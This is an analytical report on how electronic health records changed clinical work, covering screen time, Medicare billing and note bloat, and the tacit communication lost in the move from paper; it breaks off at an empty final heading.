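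The evidence on trainees conflicts. *Doctors-in-training spend very little time at patient bedside, study finds* (Medical Xpress, 2013) reports that interns at two Baltimore hospitals spent 12% of their time with patients and more than 40% at a computer. They had significantly less patient contact than interns in studies from before 2003. But hospitals first had to limit trainees' consecutive working hours in 2003, and shorter shifts could also have reduced patient contact. However, a 2016 commentary by Rosenthal and Verghese states that time with patients "has remained stable over the past six decades", according to the medical blog gutsandgrowth. Verghese is a notable source for this claim because he coined the term "iPatient". If the commentary is right, trainees' computer time must have replaced something other than time with patients, such as paper charting and errands.

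### The software or the rules?

Doctors spend a similar share of their time on the record in some places where billing matters less. The Veterans Health Administration gets most of its money from Congress, so it depends much less than a private clinic on billing for each visit. Its clinicians still spent 35% of in-person visit time on the EHR, close to the 37.0% that Sinsky and colleagues found for EHR and desk work in the examination room.

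Swedish primary care is mostly tax-funded and doesn't use American visit levels. For *Time utilization and perceived psychosocial work environment among staff*, Swedish staff reported their own time for two weeks. Doctors spent 35.9% of their working time on direct patient work, and 81.8% of this was face to face. Face-to-face work therefore took up about 29% of their time, barely more than the 27.0% in the American study. The Swedish figure may include typing during visits, in which case the Swedish doctors had less undivided time with patients than the Americans did. German hospital doctors also had little time with patients, judging by the title of Becker, Kempf and colleagues (2010), *Four minutes for a patient, twenty seconds for a relative*.

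A comparison of clinicians who use the same vendor's software gives a different impression. A. Jay Holmgren and colleagues studied health systems around the world that used software from Epic, a large American vendor, in 2019. PNHP's *The Financialization of US Health Care Is Responsible for the EHR Burden* reprints the main results:

| Minutes per day | US clinicians | Clinicians elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
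| All active EHR use | 90.2 | 59.1 |
| Notes | 40.7 | 30.7 |
| Orders | 19.5 | 8.75 |
| Messages | 12.5 | 4.8 |
| Reviewing records | 17.6 | 14.8 |

The typical American clinician spent as long in the EHR as clinicians in the top 1% by time spent elsewhere. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for the number of patients per day and the type of organisation. Only 23 of the 371 health systems were outside the United States, and hospitals configure Epic differently, so the software isn't quite the same everywhere. But the software alone seems unlikely to explain a gap this large.

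PNHP, a group of physicians who campaign for a single public insurer, attributes much of the burden to the American payment system. That is possible, but the study doesn't separate the effects of payment from those of other national differences. Notes, which must justify the bill, account for only about a third of the 31-minute gap. Orders and messages account for more than half, and American clinicians may spend longer on these for other reasons, such as who has to enter orders or how freely patients send messages.

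Arndt and colleagues likewise describe the EHR system as only one of several causes of the extra work. Doctors now enter orders that they used to give aloud, and some health systems restrict spoken orders to other staff. Someone also chose to have the software stop doctors from proceeding until they acknowledge certain items. Who does the typing matters too. Tai-Seale and colleagues point out that five specialists in the study by Sinsky and colleagues had human scribes and spent 43.9% of their time face to face with patients, compared with 23.1% for specialists without scribes. Five doctors are too few to prove much, but people hope AI scribes will have a similar effect.

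Together, the comparisons suggest that keeping a record on a screen takes a good deal of attention in any country, and that something about American practice makes it take about 50% more. Payment and regulation are likely part of the reason, so a hospital that replaced its software but kept its rules would probably see less improvement than it hoped for.

### Care at the screen

Much of the work doctors do at the screen is patient care. In the Wisconsin logs, clerical work such as notes, orders and billing made up 44% of EHR time. The other 56% went to tasks like reading earlier notes, checking medication lists, interpreting test results and answering patients. A doctor who spends ten minutes before a visit learning that her patient has already tried a drug is caring for him, even though she is looking at a screen. Verghese himself, in an interview with the Association of American Medical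 Colleges, calls it a great boon to see most laboratory results in one place.

Remote access has similar benefits. A patient can ask about a side effect without taking a morning off work, and her doctor can check the chart from home. Patients sent 1.34 billion messages through Epic between 2020 and 2025, compared with 1.77 billion office visits, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Patient portal messages doubled since 2020, study finds*. Phone calls held steady through 2022 as messages increased, epocrates notes, so the messages don't seem to have replaced calls.

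Tai-Seale and colleagues found that half of in-clinic desktop time concerned patients the doctor wasn't seeing that day. Typical fee-for-service contracts don't pay for this work, but doctors did it anyway, partly in their own evenings, so financial incentives alone don't explain it. Because doctors could protect their visits to some extent by working longer, the time budget in the clinic model wasn't fixed.

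More messages and fewer conversations may not be better for patients. Arndt and colleagues judged in 2017 that there was too little evidence that care by phone, portal or video improves health. For some needs, a message is plainly worse. A patient who writes to ask for more sleeping pills may not mention that her husband has died, but a doctor who sees her might ask why she isn't sleeping.

Doctors can use the screen during a visit without turning their attention from the patient. Ho and colleagues recommend turning it towards her so that they can look at a test result or correct the medication list together. This takes almost no effort, but the research in *Digital technology in medical visits* suggests that doctors seldom do it.

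## How did billing come to shape what the record says?

For 25 years, Medicare set the price of an office visit partly by counting items in the doctor's note. Computers let doctors add those items with almost no effort, and notes grew longer. Counting can't fully explain the growth, because notes kept growing after Medicare stopped counting in 2021.

### Paying by the item

In 1995 CMS began to tie doctors' payments to their documentation, and it issued a second set of guidelines in 1997. The American Medical Association describes the old system as one in which doctors recorded the history and the examination as bullet points, and the number of points determined the visit's billing level.

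Two sections of the note suited this method well. The *review of systems* contains the patient's answers to questions about symptoms, such as fever or shortness of breath, grouped by body system. A complete one covers 14 systems. The physical examination section is also organized by body system.

A doctor who asks about more body systems has usually done more work, so the number of systems was a reasonable proxy at first, but it fitted some patients badly. In an interview with MedicalResearch.com, *How Often Does Doctor's Note Match What Happens in Exam Room?*, the emergency physician Carl Berdahl says most doctors would agree that he needs to examine five or six systems when a patient has a heart attack. He had to document ten to get the appropriate payment for such a complex case. The billing level also depended on how difficult the doctor's decisions were, but not on how clearly she explained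 them.

### Text that costs almost nothing

When doctors kept records on paper, they had to write out every extra item, which discouraged them from recording much more than they had done. EHRs removed most of that work. A template can fill in a complete normal examination, a shortcut can import every recent laboratory result, and copying yesterday's note takes seconds.

In *Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade*, Rule, Bedrick and colleagues (2021) traced the source of the text in notes at Oregon Health & Science University. By 2018, an average of 55.9% of a note came from templates and 14.7% from copying, while clinicians typed only 29.4%.

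Donald Simborg, who began designing computerised records in the 1960s, watched doctors use one of his own systems to document things he knew they hadn't done. "These were not crooks," he says in KFF Health News' *Study: Hospitals Using Electronic Medical Records Not Bilking Medicare*. He blames a button that enters a lot of default information, and doctors always being in a hurry. A doctor who didn't examine the ears used to write nothing about them, but if the template marks them as normal, she has to notice the line and delete it.

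This proxy can become false, unlike the imaginary clinic's accurate bills. Computers made it much quicker to record an examination but no quicker to perform one, so the quickest way to raise the count is to record an examination without doing it.

### Checking notes against visits

Finding out how often this happens requires an observer in the room. Berdahl, Moran and colleagues (2019), in *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians' Observed Behavior*, followed nine emergency physicians, licensed but still training in their specialty, through 180 patient encounters at two teaching hospitals between 2016 and 2018. The physicians believed the study was about how they took histories and examined patients, and didn't know anyone would check their notes.

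Two audio recorders captured each conversation, and an observer marked every part of the physical examination on a checklist. Two of the 12 observers were emergency physicians, and the other ten were undergraduates who had scored above 97% on a video test. When a symptom could belong to several body systems, the researchers favoured the doctor by assigning it in the way that gave the most systems discussed and the fewest documented.

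The doctors documented a median of 14 systems in the review of systems, while the recordings supported a median of five. The recordings confirmed 755 of the 1,961 documented systems (38.5%). In more than half of the encounters, the doctor had written that all other systems were negative, which the researchers counted as a claim to have covered all 14. Ignoring those statements raises the confirmed share only to 54.2%.

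Observers confirmed a somewhat larger share of the physical examination, 760 of 1,429 documented systems (53.2%). This figure covers only entries that implied a visible action, such as listening to the lungs with a stethoscope. It excludes entries like "respirations unlabored", because a doctor can notice that from across the room.

The doctors usually examined the part of the body the patient had come about. Among patients with abdominal, urinary or genital complaints, the observers did not confirm 3 of 55 documented examinations of that region, compared with 27 of 33 documented examinations of the ears, nose and throat. Berdahl concludes in the interview that harm is possible but rare. That seems right for the visit itself, but a doctor who reads the note a year later cannot tell which of the normal findings somebody actually checked.

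The sample was small, with nine doctors from a single training programme. Three others took part but withdrew their data, citing privacy, when they learned the study's real purpose. The student observers could have missed things that only a physician would notice, and nobody recorded contact with patients when no observer was there. A supervising doctor also signed each note and could edit it to reflect her own findings. On the other hand, people tend to be more thorough when watched, which would make the notes look more accurate than usual.

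The study also had no paper charts for comparison and no billing data, so it can't show that computers caused the mismatch or that anyone overcharged. Even so, the gap between 14 and five is large and comes from audio recordings, so missed observations don't easily explain it. Berdahl and colleagues knew of no earlier study that had checked doctors' electronic notes by watching them work, which they attribute to the expense and to doctors' resistance to audits.

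### Longer notes and missing reasons

Rule and colleagues analysed 2.7 million notes at Oregon and found that the median outpatient note grew from 401 words in 2009 to 642 in 2018. The university had installed its EHR in 2005 and 2006, so this growth came after the switch from paper. The share of words repeated from the same author's previous note on the patient also rose, from 47.9% to 58.8%.

Clinicians' notes were 1.8% longer for each year later they had joined, so someone who arrived in 2018 would write about 26% more than a similar colleague who arrived in 2005. Rule and colleagues don't know why. We would expect this pattern from objective drift, in which newcomers take the current way of working as normal, but younger doctors may also be more comfortable with templates.

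In *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022) examined 104 million notes by all kinds of staff at the University of Pennsylvania's health system and found that half of the text repeated something already in the patient's record. The duplicated share rose from 33.0% in 2015 to 54.2% in 2020. They estimate that a doctor seeing ten patients with records of median length would have at least 85 single-spaced pages to review.

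Emergency doctors have even more to read. *Call me Dr Ishmael*, which covers 730,968 emergency visits, found that the patient's earlier notes came to 1,735 words at the median visit in 2006 and 58,662 words in 2022. Reading 58,662 words would take nearly four hours at 250 words a minute. Some of this growth happens simply because a record system keeps everything as it gets older.

International evidence on the length of notes is harder to find than evidence on the time spent on them. American users of Epic's software spend more time on notes than users elsewhere, but if templates supply most of the words, that doesn't show how much longer American notes are.

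Frayha (2025), in *How to Teach Good EHR Documentation and Deflate Bloated Chart Notes*, argues that the important parts of long notes are hard to find. Doctors writing by hand had limited space, so they had to decide what mattered, and trainees learned to do the same. Templates import all the laboratory results instead of only the significant ones, and a detail such as a recent bereavement gets lost among them. Selection was a by-product of slow handwriting that nobody had to ask for, and it became optional when doctors stopped writing by hand.

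Frayha argues from experience, and no study measures how much reasoning the average note has lost. Steinkamp and colleagues make a similar point about readers, who may give up on a bloated record and miss the reasons for earlier decisions. A doctor who doesn't know why a colleague stopped a drug may well start it again.

Copying also preserves statements that are no longer true. Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026), in *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact on Creation and Propagation*, studied progress notes in an intensive care unit at the same Oregon university. Copied text rose from 42% of trainees' notes in 2017 to 56% in 2022. They also compared the copied parts of 173 notes with orders, drug records and scan reports, and found at least one error in 86% of them. One note included a statement, copied from two days earlier, that there was no new imaging, although the patient had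 had two scans in the past 24 hours.

That rate is alarming but needs careful interpretation. One reviewer did the checking, and 61% of the errors were omissions, such as an antibiotic missing from the plan. The reviewer didn't check typed text, which could have had just as many errors. Outdated statements were the only type of error that became more common as the share of copied text rose.

### Whose purposes does the note serve?

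Some critics say the record has shifted from following the patient's progress to recording data for "institutional priorities", such as payment, legal protection, accreditation and quality programmes. In Anthropology News, Cole Crosbie reports that an internal medicine doctor who specialises in informatics told her payment is the main influence on the problem list. As a result, the doctor said, conditions that bring in no money go uncoded and those that do are overrepresented. Cole Crosbie adds that if payment depends only on whether a patient had a seizure, nobody has a reason to code the kind of seizure.

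This is one doctor's account, but it fits both the payment rules and the pattern Berdahl and colleagues found, in which unsupported entries clustered where they had the least clinical use. The argument is less convincing as a complete history, because lawyers and insurers read paper charts too, and some institutional priorities, such as preventing drug errors, are good for patients.

Steinkamp and colleagues offer an explanation that depends much less on money. EHRs inherited from paper the rule that each author writes a separate document for each encounter. If a fact from March still matters in June, the doctor can leave it in a note that nobody will open or copy it into the new one. Copying is a rational way to keep the fact visible, and banning the practice would scatter the information over hundreds of notes. Nurses' and therapists' notes also contain a lot of duplicated text, even though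 Medicare's visit levels don't depend on a nurse's care plan.

The two explanations probably account for different parts of the record. Billing is a much better explanation for recording a normal ear examination in a patient with stomach pain than for a nurse repeating yesterday's care plan.

### Did computers raise hospitals' bills?

If computers make it easier to record more, we might expect hospitals that have them to bill more. Early figures seemed to support this. *The Effect of Adoption of an Electronic Health Record on Duplicate Testing* cites a 47% rise in Medicare payments at hospitals that had received federal money for adopting EHRs, compared with 32% at hospitals without EHRs. In 2012 the Justice Department and the Department of Health and Human Services wrote to hospitals, warning them not to misuse the systems.

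However, hospitals that adopted early may have differed from the rest in other ways. Julia Adler-Milstein and Ashish Jha compared 393 hospitals that had adopted EHRs with 782 similar ones that had not. Both groups increased their billing to Medicare at essentially the same rate, according to the University of Michigan's *Electronic health records don't increase Medicare fraud, study finds* (2014). The same was true of for-profit hospitals and others with a strong motive to raise their revenue. Jha had expected an effect, but Adler-Milstein had not, because she thought hospitals were already getting as much as they could from their bills.

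Simborg objected that they had looked in the wrong place, because hospitals had long used software to maximise payments for inpatient stays, while the new tools were changing emergency departments and outpatient clinics. His objection is good because the item counts applied to visits, not to hospital stays. Nationally, use of the two highest codes for office visits rose by 17% between 2001 and 2010, but that alone doesn't show that computers caused the rise.

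Later economic studies of inpatients have conflicting findings. They mostly measure *coding intensity*, which is how severe or complex patients appear in the billing codes, whatever their actual condition. In *How do Hospitals Respond to Payment Incentives?*, Gowrisankaran, Joiner and Lin (2019) studied the effects of a 2007 reform that made Medicare's hospital codes more complicated. Immediately afterwards, hospitals with electronic records reported 1.25 percentage points more high-paying codes. The increase occurred only in non-surgical admissions, where Gowrisankaran and colleagues think computers save the most coding work. After the reform, hospitals no longer used high codes more often where those codes paid more, so the saving in coding work seems a better explanation for the increase than the pursuit of higher payments.

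Ganju, Atasoy and Pavlou (2022), in *Do Electronic Health Record Systems Increase Medicare Reimbursements?*, found that hospitals reported more complex patients when they adopted order entry. The added complexity cost Medicare an estimated $1 billion a year, about 1% of the $109.8 billion it spent on hospital stays in fiscal 2019. The effect was weaker where Medicare's recovery auditors, who look for improper payments, were active. It shrank most where the auditors had learned to spot templates and copied text, which suggests that some patients were less complex than their records indicated.

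A reasonable counterargument is that hospitals used to bill too little. A busy doctor with a paper chart might treat a patient's kidney disease and forget to write it down, and the hospital would lose money it was owed. Better records would then raise payments without anyone cheating. Lin and Joiner (2025), in *Shall we blame health IT for Medicare overpayments?*, call this "complete coding", as opposed to "bill inflation". Claims data can't distinguish the two because both appear as higher bills.

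Lin and Joiner analyzed 3.5 million audits of inpatient claims from 2009 to 2015. Underpayments were 11.7% lower at hospitals with advanced electronic records, while overpayments were no higher, according to UMass Amherst's *Study of Medicare Claims Finds Electronic Medical Records Boost Hospital Bottom Lines*. The drop in underpayments was 49.6% at for-profit hospitals, which had presumably worked hardest to reduce them.

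This is good evidence that some of the increase was legitimate, but an auditor working from the record can't detect a diagnosis that the record supports but the patient never had. The audits were also national by 2010, so most of the data come from years when hospitals knew they might be audited. Ganju and colleagues and Lin and Joiner could therefore both be right, if hospitals behave differently when they might be audited.

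At the other end of the range, Lee and Choi (2021), in *Improved efficiency of coding systems with health information technology*, found that California hospitals that spent 10% more on information technology reported patients who were 0.09% less complex. The result is small and only marginally significant, so it is best read as no sign of an increase. Lee and Choi also list earlier studies on both sides. In one, electronic records made *upcoding* (billing for more than the care justified) easier at a large eye practice, the kind of outpatient setting Simborg was worried about.

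Coding intensity kept rising after nearly all hospitals had computers. The number of stays billed at the highest severity level rose by almost 20% between fiscal 2014 and 2019, and these stays came to account for nearly half of Medicare's inpatient spending, as Fierce Healthcare reports from the inspector general's review. The number of stays at every other level fell. *More hospitals billing at highest severity level; HHS suggests targeted reviews*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that stays at the highest level also got shorter on average. That would be surprising if patients were really getting sicker.

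The mix of patients could have changed, and hospitals may have learned to treat them faster, so this isn't proof of upcoding. A more rigorous analysis of five states by Crespin, Dworsky and colleagues (2024) linked upcoding to as much as two-thirds of the growth in the highest-intensity stays. The inspector general wanted Medicare to review the stays most vulnerable to upcoding, but CMS did not agree to do so (JD Supra).

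These later trends are weak evidence of the effect of EHRs themselves, since hardly any hospitals still used paper records and could serve as a comparison. Together, the studies suggest that computers raised coding intensity modestly, and that part of the rise corrected under-billing.

### When Medicare stopped counting

On 1 January 2021, history and examination items stopped counting towards the billing level of an office visit, so a longer review of systems no longer increased a doctor's payment. If payment by the item had kept notes long, they should have become shorter after the change.

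Billing changed almost at once, but notes barely changed. Nate Apathy and colleagues compared the four months before the change with the four months after it, using data on 303,547 clinicians. The share of visits billed at level five rose by 1.85 percentage points to 10.1%, a relative increase of more than a fifth, according to Healio's *Billing code updates intended to reduce EHR time* (2022). Notes grew by an average of 24 characters, and documentation time fell by about four seconds a visit. The higher levels don't necessarily mean that doctors overcharged, because the new rules also gave them credit for work outside the visit.

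Four months may be too short for habits to change, but longer studies found little more. *Physician Electronic Health Record Use After Changes in US Centers for Medicare* (Maisel, Thombley and colleagues, 2023) followed 18,392 physicians who used another vendor's system. A year after the starting period, they spent 6.6 to 16.2 seconds less on documentation per visit, depending on specialty, and the time had already been falling before the change. CMS had predicted a saving of only 19 seconds.

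*Two Years After Coding Changes Sought to Decrease Documentation, Notes Remain 'Bloated'* (Bartelt, Joyce and colleagues, 2023), a study by Epic's researchers, found that the average note grew by 8.1% between May 2020 and April 2023, while the time spent writing it fell by 11.1%, from 5.4 to 4.8 minutes. About 40% of clinicians shortened their notes. The study has no comparison group and starts early in the pandemic, so it can't isolate the effect of the coding changes.

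The old rules may still have caused the growth. Removing them didn't reverse it because the templates were still there. A clinic was paid for adding a list of 14 systems to its template, but nobody pays it to take the list out. Lawyers and others also still read the notes, so the objective stayed roughly the same after the rules were removed.

Doctors did feel some difference. Maisel, Thombley and colleagues (2025), in *Primary Care Physician Perceptions of the Impact of CMS E/M Coding Changes*, surveyed 87 primary care physicians at a university health system that had trained them in the new rules. About 84% felt they spent less time and effort on the review of systems. Measured documentation time fell only from 31.6 to 30.4 minutes per visit, and the doctors who felt the most relief weren't the ones who had saved the most time. Their average rating of their documentation rose from 5.7 to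 6.3 on a scale from one (mostly for billing) to ten (mostly for patient care).

In the same survey, 27% said they now spent more effort on the assessment and plan, the part of the note that explains what the doctor thinks and intends to do. Doctors may be recording more of their reasoning again, or they may be using that section to justify the visit level, which now depends on the complexity of their decisions. Relief was less common in a national survey of family physicians, where only 39% said the new rules had reduced their burden, according to slides published with Apathy (2022), in *Impact of E/M Guidelines on Billing & Notes*.

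Rewriting templates can shorten notes. Among clinicians who shortened their notes, Apathy attributes 55% to 64% of the reduction to shorter templates and, for those who wrote the longest notes, much of the rest to less copying. Frayha describes a trial in which medical students received training and a template with little automatic text. Their notes were 35% shorter and more accurate than other students' and took less time to write.

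Experienced doctors may save less time. When the new approach reached emergency medicine in 2023, one team rewrote the templates for nine emergency departments and cut 872 words from the average note, according to EB Medicine. The doctors still spent about as long on documentation, presumably because nobody had typed most of the deleted words in the first place.

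## Which unwritten practices were lost, and how do we know?

The best-measured loss is of doctors' visits to the radiology department. After one hospital stopped using film, in-person consultations about ordinary X-rays fell by 82%. The few before-and-after studies of conversation between doctors and nurses have conflicting results. Evidence about the patient's story comes from one close study of a single clinic, and evidence about the signals in handwriting is little more than anecdote.

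All of these were *tacit practices*, working habits that do something useful but appear in no procedure or specification.

### Why good records leave things out

In the 1960s, the sociologist Harold Garfinkel tried to use the files of a psychiatric outpatient clinic to find out how it chose which applicants to treat. The files were full of gaps, and in "Good organizational reasons for 'bad' clinic records", a chapter of *Studies in Ethnomethodology* (1967), he argued that the staff had good reasons for leaving them. Filling in forms took time from other work, and nobody could tell the staff which details a researcher would want years later. They also wrote for colleagues, who knew the clinic and its patients well enough to work out what a sparse entry meant. An outsider who wanted to count things lacked that knowledge.

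In *Documents and professional practice: "bad" organisational reasons for "good" clinical records*, Heath and Luff (2009) studied British general practitioners, whose paper entry for a visit might consist of a date, a complaint and a drug. Doctors read these entries in sequence, so if one named a drug but no complaint, a colleague could infer that the patient had returned with the same problem. If the diagnosis was obvious from the prescription, the doctor could leave it out, and its absence suggested an ordinary case. The order of the items, the wording and the omissions all carried information to readers who knew how such notes normally looked.

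The practices then got a computer system that fixed the order in which doctors went through the record, separated items that used to be side by side, and limited the length of entries. Doctors kept both paper and electronic records, and neither worked well. An analyst who asked these doctors what a record contains would probably have heard "date, complaint, drug" and built a database with three fields, in which an empty complaint field would just be missing data.

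### The conversation that came with an order

*Order creation and communication in healthcare* (2003) found in fieldwork that drug orders emerge from exchanges among doctors, nurses, patients, relatives and others, even though an order looks like one doctor's instruction. In *Computerized Physician Order Entry and Communication*, Dykstra (2003) describes an emergency room nurse asking a doctor whether he wanted to give 125 mg of a steroid. He said yes as he entered the order, and anyone reading it later would assume the idea was his.

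Dykstra analysed five years of observations and interviews from hospitals in Virginia, California and Washington State. When orders were handwritten, the doctor had to hand them to someone or phone. That gave the nurse a chance to question the order, add something the doctor hadn't noticed, and hear the plan for the day. Once doctors could enter orders from anywhere, they did, and nurses complained that doctors weren't around to answer questions. Staff also found it harder to get trainee doctors to come and see patients who needed it.

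The University of Michigan's hospital lost a more specific signal, the doctor's return call, when it introduced order entry in April 2008. Nurses used to page a doctor with a request, and the doctor called back to discuss it. With order entry, a doctor who received a text page could place the order at the nearest computer instead. *The brave new world of electronic communications* (Today's Hospitalist, 2009) reports that within two weeks nurses were calling meetings because, without the return call, they weren't sure whether anyone had acted on their requests. One of the hospital's doctors answered that nurses see new orders very quickly in the system, so a call is often unnecessary. He may well be right about the order itself, but a doctor in Seattle told the magazine that when he gets a page asking for a nausea drug, he doesn't learn what caused the nausea, as he would have on the phone.

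One person Dykstra quotes called the new arrangement "an illusion of communication". The phrase now refers to the assumption that once someone enters something into the system, whoever needs to know will see it and act on it.

*Situational (Un)Awareness* (Abramson and Kaushal, 2011) describes a 75-year-old man who came into hospital with a dangerous infection of the bile ducts. A doctor ordered intravenous antibiotics at 8 p.m. on Tuesday, and the system scheduled the first dose for the next standard time, midnight. The pharmacist thought four hours was too long and typed in 9 p.m., but the computer scheduled the dose for 9 p.m. on Wednesday, and he didn't notice. Nurses on two shifts looked after the patient without asking why he wasn't getting antibiotics. The senior doctor found out on Wednesday morning. Abramson and Kaushal think the delay would probably not have happened if the doctor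 had told the nurse the plan. This is a single case, and paper orders go astray too, but it clearly shows how an electronic order can create the illusion that treatment is under way. The doctor and the pharmacist knew the order existed and assumed that somebody was giving the drug.

In 2006 Emily Campbell and colleagues included the illusion in a typology of the unintended consequences of order entry, based on examples from an expert panel and from fieldwork at five hospitals that used it successfully. Ash, Sittig and colleagues (2007), in *The Extent and Importance of Unintended Consequences*, list its nine types:

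- more work, or new work, for doctors
- a poor fit between the software and the order in which people do things
- endless demands for equipment, training and upkeep
- paper that refuses to disappear
- changed communication
- strong emotions, many of them negative
- new kinds of error, such as clicking on the name next to the right one
- shifts of power, often away from doctors
- dependence on a system that sometimes fails

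People who keep using paper may need it for something the new system doesn't do, so these workarounds are a useful warning sign.

Ash and colleagues then telephoned 176 American hospitals that used order entry. At 84% of them, the person who answered rated changes in communication as moderately to very important. The rating covered changes for better and for worse. In about half of the comments, respondents said that staff no longer needed to clarify so many orders, and in the other half they said that people no longer talked to each other enough. Most respondents worked in information technology and had clinical backgrounds, so they may have favoured the system.

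### Did doctors and nurses really talk less?

Some of the few figures from before and after a switch to an EHR come from Tampa General Hospital in Florida. In August 2011, two months before the hospital installed its EHR, researchers interviewed the nurses of 75 patients, and 67% had spoken face to face with the patient's doctor that day. A year later, 51% of 123 nurses had. Phone calls made up part of the difference. The share who had communicated with the doctor at all fell from 69% to 61%, which could easily be chance. But the researchers also asked the doctor, the nurse and the patient separately about the plan for the day, and their answers agreed less after the switch. The share of patients who said they didn't know how long they would be in hospital rose from 18.5% to 46.7%. The study covered one hospital and had no comparison group, so something other than the EHR may have caused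 these changes.

Park, Lee and Chen (2012), in *The effects of EMR deployment on doctors' work practices*, help to explain how the talk could have disappeared. They watched an emergency department from three months before its doctors' notes went electronic until three months after. Doctors had less contact with nurses after the change, and order entry can't have been the cause because the department had not yet computerised its orders. Supervising doctors used to finish their paper charts at the nursing station. With the new system, doctors typed their notes in a separate charting room, and the notes took four to five times as long. The doctors no longer had that reason to be near the nurses, and they had much less time to spend with them.

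Robert Wachter, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, describes the same thing on his own wards. Doctors once had to sit at the nurses' station because the charts were there. Now they see patients on the 14th floor and go down to a room on the 9th to use the computers. "We gave that no thought whatsoever when we went digital," he says in the Leonard Davis Institute of Health Economics' *Inadvertently Disconnecting Place-Based Clinical Communications*.

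Other studies found little or no loss. Pelayo, Anceaux and colleagues (2013), in *A comparison of the impact of CPOE implementation and organizational determinants*, studied eight wards, where doctors and nurses communicated in one of three ways: on a shared round, in a briefing, or whenever they had the chance. This choice affected communication about drugs, but order entry made no significant difference among wards organised in the same way. *The effects of Computerized Provider Order Entry implementation on communication* reports on questionnaires given to intensive care staff six months before the switch to order entry, and three months and a year after it. Communication suffered in the short term, but not overall, and especially not in the long term.

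These results are consistent with each other if staff keep talking wherever they have another occasion to do so. A new, fully computerised hospital in Arizona put workstations in the corridors outside patients' rooms, and one of its doctors holds rounds with a senior nurse, often joined by a pharmacist and a social worker. He told Today's Hospitalist that the nurses often enter the orders as he goes. This explanation is incomplete, though. We would expect order entry to harm communication most on wards that relied on chance meetings, but Pelayo and colleagues report no significant effect there either.

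Some people also talk more than before. Although the nurses had lost the trainee doctors' company, Dykstra found that the trainees liked working together in their team room, where they could get help from one another.

### The walk to the reading room

An X-ray used to be a sheet of film, and a doctor who wanted to see it usually had to go to the radiology department's reading room. In *Has Technology Ruined the Radiology Profession?*, an excerpt from his book on computerised medicine, Wachter (2015) remembers these visits from his student days in the 1980s. The radiologist taught the students and helped everyone, including senior surgeons, interpret their films.

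The radiologists learned from these visits too. One told researchers that a doctor's visit let him find out "what's really going on with the patient". Wachter quotes Allison Tillack, a radiologist and anthropologist who watched radiologists at work for a year. She observes that doctors rarely put their hunches, second thoughts and frustrations with families in the record, and share them only in private or semi-private conversation.

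Hospitals then moved their images onto computers. In 2000 only 8% of American hospitals had some version of the technology, and by 2008 more than three quarters did. Doctors could look at an X-ray on any screen, so they no longer had to make the trip.

Reiner, Siegel and colleagues (1999), in *Impact of filmless radiology on frequency of clinician consultations with radiologists*, studied the Baltimore Veterans Affairs Medical Center, an early adopter of filmless radiology. The rate of in-person consultations fell by 82% for ordinary X-rays and by 44% for cross-sectional images such as CT scans, even though the department was doing more studies. Reiner and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to easy access to the images.

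Visits about CT scans may have fallen less than visits about ordinary X-rays because CT scans are harder for other doctors to read, so more of those visits were probably for the radiologist's opinion. If so, many of the lost X-ray visits were mainly to see the image, and the 82% overstates how much advice disappeared. But a doctor who came only to see the image might still have told the radiologist that the patient had just returned from abroad.

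Filmless imaging brought large gains. In *Impact of filmless imaging on the frequency of clinician review* (1998), Reiner, Siegel and colleagues found that clinicians looked at images more often, and 98% of those surveyed said images were easier to get. Wachter thinks few people would want to go back to film. He recalls hunting for old films that would show whether a spot on the lung had been there for years. He usually failed to find them, and patients often had unnecessary biopsies as a result.

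Clinicians' visits to the radiology reading room are hard to revive once they have stopped. Insurers cut the fee for each reading, so radiologists read more images to keep up their incomes and had less time for visitors. When Wachter took his trainees to the reading room years later, none of the eight or so radiologists turned round, and the one who eventually helped asked Wachter whether he had looked at the official report. Tillack found that clinicians had come to see the visits as a waste of time, and radiologists saw them as interruptions.

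Radiologists could look in the patient's record for some of the information that visiting doctors used to give them in a sentence. In *Radiologist Use of and Perceived Need for Patient Data Access* (2008), most of the radiologists surveyed wanted more clinical information and said it would affect their reports, but the time it took to look it up put them off. The loss isn't the same everywhere. AuntMinnieEurope's *Referring doctors prefer approachable radiologists* describes a study of three Belfast hospital sites, which concluded that doctors need not value radiologists less after the switch, as long as they still find them approachable.

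### The patient's story

A doctor might write, "Stopped the tablets because they made her dizzy, and then her blood pressure went up." To write this, the doctor has to decide what caused what. If the doctor fills in fields instead, the record has a stop date for the tablets, an onset date for the dizziness and a row of blood pressure readings, and the next doctor has to guess how they are connected.

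Vimla Patel and colleagues studied this change in a diabetes clinic (*Impact of a computer-based patient record system on data collection, knowledge organization*, 2000). They compared how physicians organised information in paper and computer records, and filmed them using the computer with patients. The paper records were structured as narratives, while the computer records consisted of separate items, and the two also differed in content. Physicians began to follow the computer record's structure when they talked with patients, which affected what they asked and therefore what they learned. Some of the new habits persisted when they went back to paper.

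That last finding matters for anyone who hopes to reverse such a change by replacing the software. But it comes from a small study in one clinic, and the comparison shows that physicians worked differently, not that they made worse decisions. A good story can also mislead. If the first doctor was wrong about why the patient felt dizzy, a convincing account will encourage the next doctor to repeat the mistake, whereas a list of facts might make her think again.

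*The impact of computerised physician order entry and clinical decision support*, a more recent interview study of hospital pharmacists and physicians, found that staff could see which treatments had changed but mostly couldn't find out why. The systems had no place to record a rationale. When a pharmacist asked whether a change was deliberate, physicians often struggled to answer, and they wanted a timeline to reconstruct the patient's treatment. The study did not measure how often the missing reason led to a wrong prescription.

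### Handwriting, position and thickness

In the emergency department that Park and colleagues studied, the trainee wrote on the left half of the paper chart and the supervising doctor on the right, so any reader could tell which judgements came from the more experienced doctor. With the electronic note, the two doctors no longer wrote in separate spaces, this distinction became less clear, and supervisors shifted more of the documentation to trainees. The researchers observed the change directly, over about 106 hours, but only in one department.

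The evidence for other physical signals is mostly individual remarks. Someone in the survey by Ash and colleagues pointed out that a paper chart's location, colour and thickness help people notice that they have the wrong patient, and that these cues vanish when every record opens in an identical window. The Seattle doctor said he used to recognise colleagues' personalities from their handwriting and dictation. Now specialists who dislike typing leave two or three lines, and he finds it hard to tell what they were thinking. Both remarks are believable, but we can't tell from them how often the signals helped.

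Informal notes have sometimes moved outside the official record rather than disappearing. A doctor in West Virginia told Today's Hospitalist that nurses stick notes on his computer monitor to tell him which orders they need. Wachter's hospital added a separate handover system in which doctors write down what to do if a particular thing happens overnight. The official note tends to leave out this sort of practical advice.

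### The trouble with writing it down

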